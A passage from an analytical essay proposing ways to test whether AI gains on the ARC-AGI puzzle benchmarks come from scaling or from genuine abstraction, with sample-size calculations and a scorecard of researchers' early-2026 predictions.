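Systems with many parts, such as Frieder's, are harder to test this way, because removing one part may do little if others make up for it. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, one of his selected entries switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning after six of its nine hours. Comparing results from before and after the switch would mix up the effect of that training with differences in the games' difficulty.

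### Puzzles written after training ends

New puzzles can't have been in a frozen model's training data, but they may resemble that data closely enough to allow the overfitting that Chollet and colleagues worry about. The third test therefore needs two new sets of puzzles, one written by ARC's designers and one by people who have never worked on ARC.

Suppose a model scores 92% on the existing hidden puzzles, 90% on the new set from ARC's designers and 75% on the outsiders' set. If people find all three equally hard, the 15-point gap between the new sets suggests that the model was familiar with the ARC designers' habits. The outsiders should also choose their own colour code, because Gemini 3 Deep Think evidently recognized ARC's.

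The launch of ARC-AGI-3 came close to this test, since the models were finished before the hidden games appeared. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that no frontier model reached 1%. That fits the scaling account, but the official harness may have kept the models from showing abilities they already had. OpenAI found that no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of a game called cd82, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. A fair test would give each frozen model a harness known to work well, and keep that harness fixed too.

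### The length and reach of a rule

In the fourth test, the system writes its rule as a program, and the tester compares it with the designer's program for the same puzzle. To avoid mistaking wordy code for a complicated rule, both programs must use the same language, and the tester should first remove unused code and comments.

Length alone is weak evidence, because a wrong rule can be as short as the intended one and a clumsy program may be right every time. The tester should run both programs on thousands of new grids. Some of these should expose likely mistakes, for example by placing a thin L-shape beside a rectangle that looks smaller but has a larger area. If the system's rule is short and agrees with the designer's on nearly all the grids, the system has found the intended abstraction or one that works equally well.

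Interactive games suit this test because agents already write programs for them. In the harness by Zeng and colleagues, the model must first decide which objects and variables to track, then work out how they change after each move and write that down as an executable program. The game's source code contains the intended rule, so a tester could compare its length with that of the model's program, then run both from thousands of random positions and count how often they produce the same next board.

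ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with the PRO-LONG harness, which let it run code. For the maze game tu93, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. A tester could examine each program separately, and might find that the rule for patrols is short and accurate while the one for combat is long and unreliable.

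For closed models that answer without writing a program, the test can show whether they are able to write a compact rule but not whether they normally rely on one.

### Savings after practice

Continual-ARC already provides most of the fifth test, because it measures how much a system saves on unseen puzzles when it keeps its memory. It would benefit from another control group, made up of copies of the model that practise in the same harness before the test, on puzzles with unrelated rules. Any improvement in those copies would come from getting used to the harness, and the tester could subtract it.

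Another way to measure savings is by the number of steps in a puzzle. According to Vahdati and colleagues, a program-writing system called ConceptSearch generates 400 candidates for a two-step puzzle and 8,000 for a three-step one. Suppose a system solves "find the largest object and count its holes" and stores the combination as a single operation. If a later puzzle adds a third step, such as looking up a colour, that system would have only two steps to find and should need about 400 candidates. If it still needs 8,000, it has stored a solution but can't build on it.

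The scaling account predicts that the number of candidates will keep multiplying with each step unless the system has practised on similar combinations. To rule out such practice, the tester should use combinations that appear in no public puzzle. The tester should also check that the system can easily do each step on its own.

### Problems that no known concept solves

It is hard to say exactly when a problem requires a new concept, because any rule for a grid can be written in terms of single cells, so known concepts are always enough in principle. Description length gives a more practical definition. A new concept is worth having if it shortens the total description of a group of problems, counting the length of the concept's own definition.

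Suppose each puzzle in a group has a rule that takes 90 bits to write with known concepts. A new concept takes 70 bits to define and shortens each rule to 30 bits. For one puzzle, the new concept raises the total from 90 bits to 100. For ten puzzles, it reduces the total from 900 bits to 370. One hard puzzle therefore can't show that a system has invented a useful concept. The test needs a group of puzzles, and a system that has invented the concept should solve the later ones with less effort than the first.

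Success would be hard to explain by practice on similar puzzles. Failure would be less informative, because the abstraction account only requires systems to find short, reusable rules, which they can do by combining concepts they already have, and most people rarely invent concepts either. A success could also come from a concept borrowed from a distant field, or from a search that tried nearly everything. Reuse on the later problems would make the search explanation less likely, but it wouldn't help rule out borrowing.

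ARC-AGI-1 can't serve as this test if all its concepts appear in the public training puzzles. Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes closer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen 2026) gives an early answer of "No", based on an experiment in which models fell far short of a training method that humans had recently developed. However, that method may have been a clever combination of known ideas. Such a test also soon stops being useful, since models trained after the method's publication can learn it from the literature.

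### ARC-AGI-4

Faisal reports that the Foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The benchmark is meant to address what the organizers call the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas rather than just the application of known ones. In September, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors.

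That purpose matches the sixth test, but whether the design does too depends on details these announcements leave open, including how answers will be checked. If a program can check them, a system may succeed by trying enormous numbers of candidates. If human judges decide what counts as a new idea, scores will depend partly on their taste. The Foundation seems aware of the first problem. According to Faisal, it described 2026 as the year frontier AI showed it could exhaustively work through open problems once someone had formalized them. Its examples were OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude.

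Every earlier version was meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Chollet said in 2024 that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create such tasks any more. Problems that require real invention may be hard for most people, so the Foundation will have to find ones that ordinary testers can solve by coming up with something new, or drop the requirement that tasks be easy for people.

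ARC-AGI-4 would meet the condition best if each new concept helped solve several hidden problems and the scoring gave credit for reusing it. A set of unrelated problems would also measure something worthwhile, but it couldn't distinguish a reusable idea from one that happened to work once.

### How many puzzles the tests need

Most of these tests look for differences of a few points, and ARC's hidden sets are too small to detect them reliably. If a system has probability *p* of solving each of *n* puzzles, and the puzzles are independent, the 95% margin is approximately

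1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

For a score of 85% on 120 puzzles, the margin of error is 6.4 percentage points, so the system's score on a very large set of similar puzzles could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 91%. When two such systems take separate sets of 120 puzzles, the margin for the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or about 9 points.

By this standard, chance can't explain the rise from 24.03% to 91.25% in the Kaggle contest, but it could easily explain the four-point gap between Frieder's 87.22% and Yi-Chia Chen's 91.25%, which were measured on different hidden sets.

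The table gives the number of puzzles needed to detect a 3-point difference when scores are near 85%. With the number in the middle column, an observed 3-point difference would just equal the margin of error, so the test would detect a real difference of that size only about half the time. A well-planned test should use the larger number in the last column.

| Design | Puzzles for a 3-point margin | Puzzles to detect a real difference 80% of the time |
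|---|---|---|
| Each system gets its own puzzles | about 1,090 | about 2,200 |
| Same puzzles, systems disagree on 20% | about 850 | about 1,740 |
| Same puzzles, systems disagree on 10% | about 430 | about 870 |

Testing both systems on the same puzzles is useful because only the puzzles that one solves and the other fails help show which is better. If the systems disagree on 12 of 120 puzzles, one must solve at least ten of those 12 for the difference to be statistically significant on the usual test. That is a lead of at least eight puzzles, or 6.7 percentage points.

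Programs can easily generate thousands of grids, but results on grids with the same rule aren't independent. A system that misunderstands a rule will probably fail on most of the grids that use it. A thousand grids from 20 rules may therefore provide little more evidence than 20 puzzles.

Choosing the best of many entries also inflates a score. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the two Kaggle contests of 2026. Suppose 100 entries can each solve 85% of puzzles on average, and each is tested on 120 puzzles. If their mistakes were independent, the highest score would be about 93% on average. Real entries tend to fail on the same puzzles, which reduces the effect, but a top place on a running leaderboard is still partly due to luck.

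The margin of error is even larger for the games, and could be up to 11 points with 55 hidden games and a score around 75%. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra differ by 10.9 points in the standard harness, and only a game-by-game comparison could establish whether that gap is more than chance.

### What the accounts predict about the pace of progress

If scaling explains the gains, progress should follow growth in computing power and training data coverage. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Its *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) reports faster growth in the capacity to run AI agents, a measure that counts all chips sold to date and reflects how well newer chips suit such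 work. Epoch AI expects growth in this capacity to slow.

At the survey's slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in cost, 2.5-fold growth would add roughly 6 points in a year, and 4.6-fold growth would add roughly 10. The best open score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 54% in late 2025 to 95.8% in November 2026. At that slope, a rise this large would take about 600 times the computation.

This counts against the simplest version of the scaling account, in which the supply of computing power sets the pace of progress, but it doesn't refute a version that gives more weight to data. The slope describes spending per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, while Epoch AI's figures cover the whole industry. A company can devote a growing share of its computers to practice on one kind of problem, so progress could be much faster than the growth in chips wherever practice problems are easy to generate.

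The abstraction account predicts that gains will spread to fields with little data. To test this, forecasters have to separate the effect of data from the effect of feedback. Mathematics has plenty of data and fast feedback. Machine-learning research lacks fast feedback but also has plenty of data, so neither field can show what happens when data are scarce.

A more informative test would use a field with little data and fast feedback, such as a newly invented board game or an artificial language with an automatic grammar checker. The strict scaling account predicts weak results in such a field until companies generate practice material for it, while the abstraction account predicts good results from the start.

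### Scoring the statements of early 2026

In early 2026, several researchers described what AI systems still lacked. Not all of their statements were explicit forecasts, but calling a weakness fundamental implies that more of the same methods won't remove it.

| Statement | Result by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vahdati and colleagues: composition is unsolved because of a limit in current designs | GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 | Wrong for puzzles of this kind |
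| Vahdati and colleagues: interactive learning is unsolved | 81.2% standard and 100% adapter on ARC-AGI-3 | Out of date by September |
| Vahdati and colleagues: systems may next discover their own building blocks while solving a problem | Astra invented a notation while playing | Partly right |
| Chollet and colleagues: accuracy on the first two versions is mainly an engineering problem | The best Kaggle score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% | Well supported |
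| Chollet and colleagues: efficiency requires new science and ideas | Large gains, but people still cost less in the games | Mixed |
| ARC Prize: AI will keep needing more moves than people | Astra averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline | Wrong |

Companies might have overcome the limit on composition by changing their designs without saying so. But Frieder's high-scoring entry belongs to a general type that the survey had covered. The survey also attributed the limit to the lack of a built-in mechanism for dividing a problem into parts. Either systems now divide problems without a special mechanism, or the puzzles don't require one.

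The statement about interactive learning was accurate when they made it. The best score they had was 12.58%, from a 2025 preview with six games. They inferred that skills learned on fixed puzzles don't carry over to active exploration, and the results of weaker models such as Inkling 2 Small still support that inference.

Their suggestion about building blocks has held up better than their diagnosis. They described the next frontier as systems that discover, compress and recombine operations within a single attempt. In the game s5i5, Astra made up names for the mechanisms and used them to write plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The names gave it a compact vocabulary that it could combine in new ways as it played. This falls short of their description because Astra didn't invent the ideas of extending and retracting, and nobody has shown that it can use the notation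 in another game.

The Kaggle results fit Chollet and colleagues' view of accuracy, since engineering progress usually comes from many small improvements like Frieder's. In its December 2025 review, the ARC Prize Foundation also expected open-source refinement methods to push AI reasoning further in 2026, and Frieder's entry includes a refinement step.

Whether AI systems are as efficient as people depends on the measure. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected Astra and its rivals to explore more than people, even in games they could finish. People still cost less, however. ARC Prize paid testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. If Astra's best run covered 55 games once, it cost about $342 per game, or roughly 19 to 27 times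 as much. ARC Prize also put the cost of the electricity a tester's brain uses at 0.067 cents per game. Astra's cost per game is about 500,000 times that, but this compares a company's price with the cost of energy alone.

It is harder to judge whether the gains in efficiency required new science. Retained reasoning, compaction and searchable logs look more like engineering, but companies haven't disclosed how they trained the models that use them. Chollet and colleagues also wrote in January that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" belonged to science fiction. The year's mathematical proofs make that claim harder to defend, though they don't necessarily show that the machines adapt efficiently.

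Both accounts can be tested with predictions made before ARC-AGI-4 launches. If the strict scaling account is right, models finished before the launch will score low, and later ones will improve within months as companies build practice problems. If the abstraction account is right, some existing models will do well immediately, provided their harness preserves what they learn. The Foundation could test this by running GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on launch day, then again six months later alongside newer models, with the same harness and a fresh set of hidden problems.
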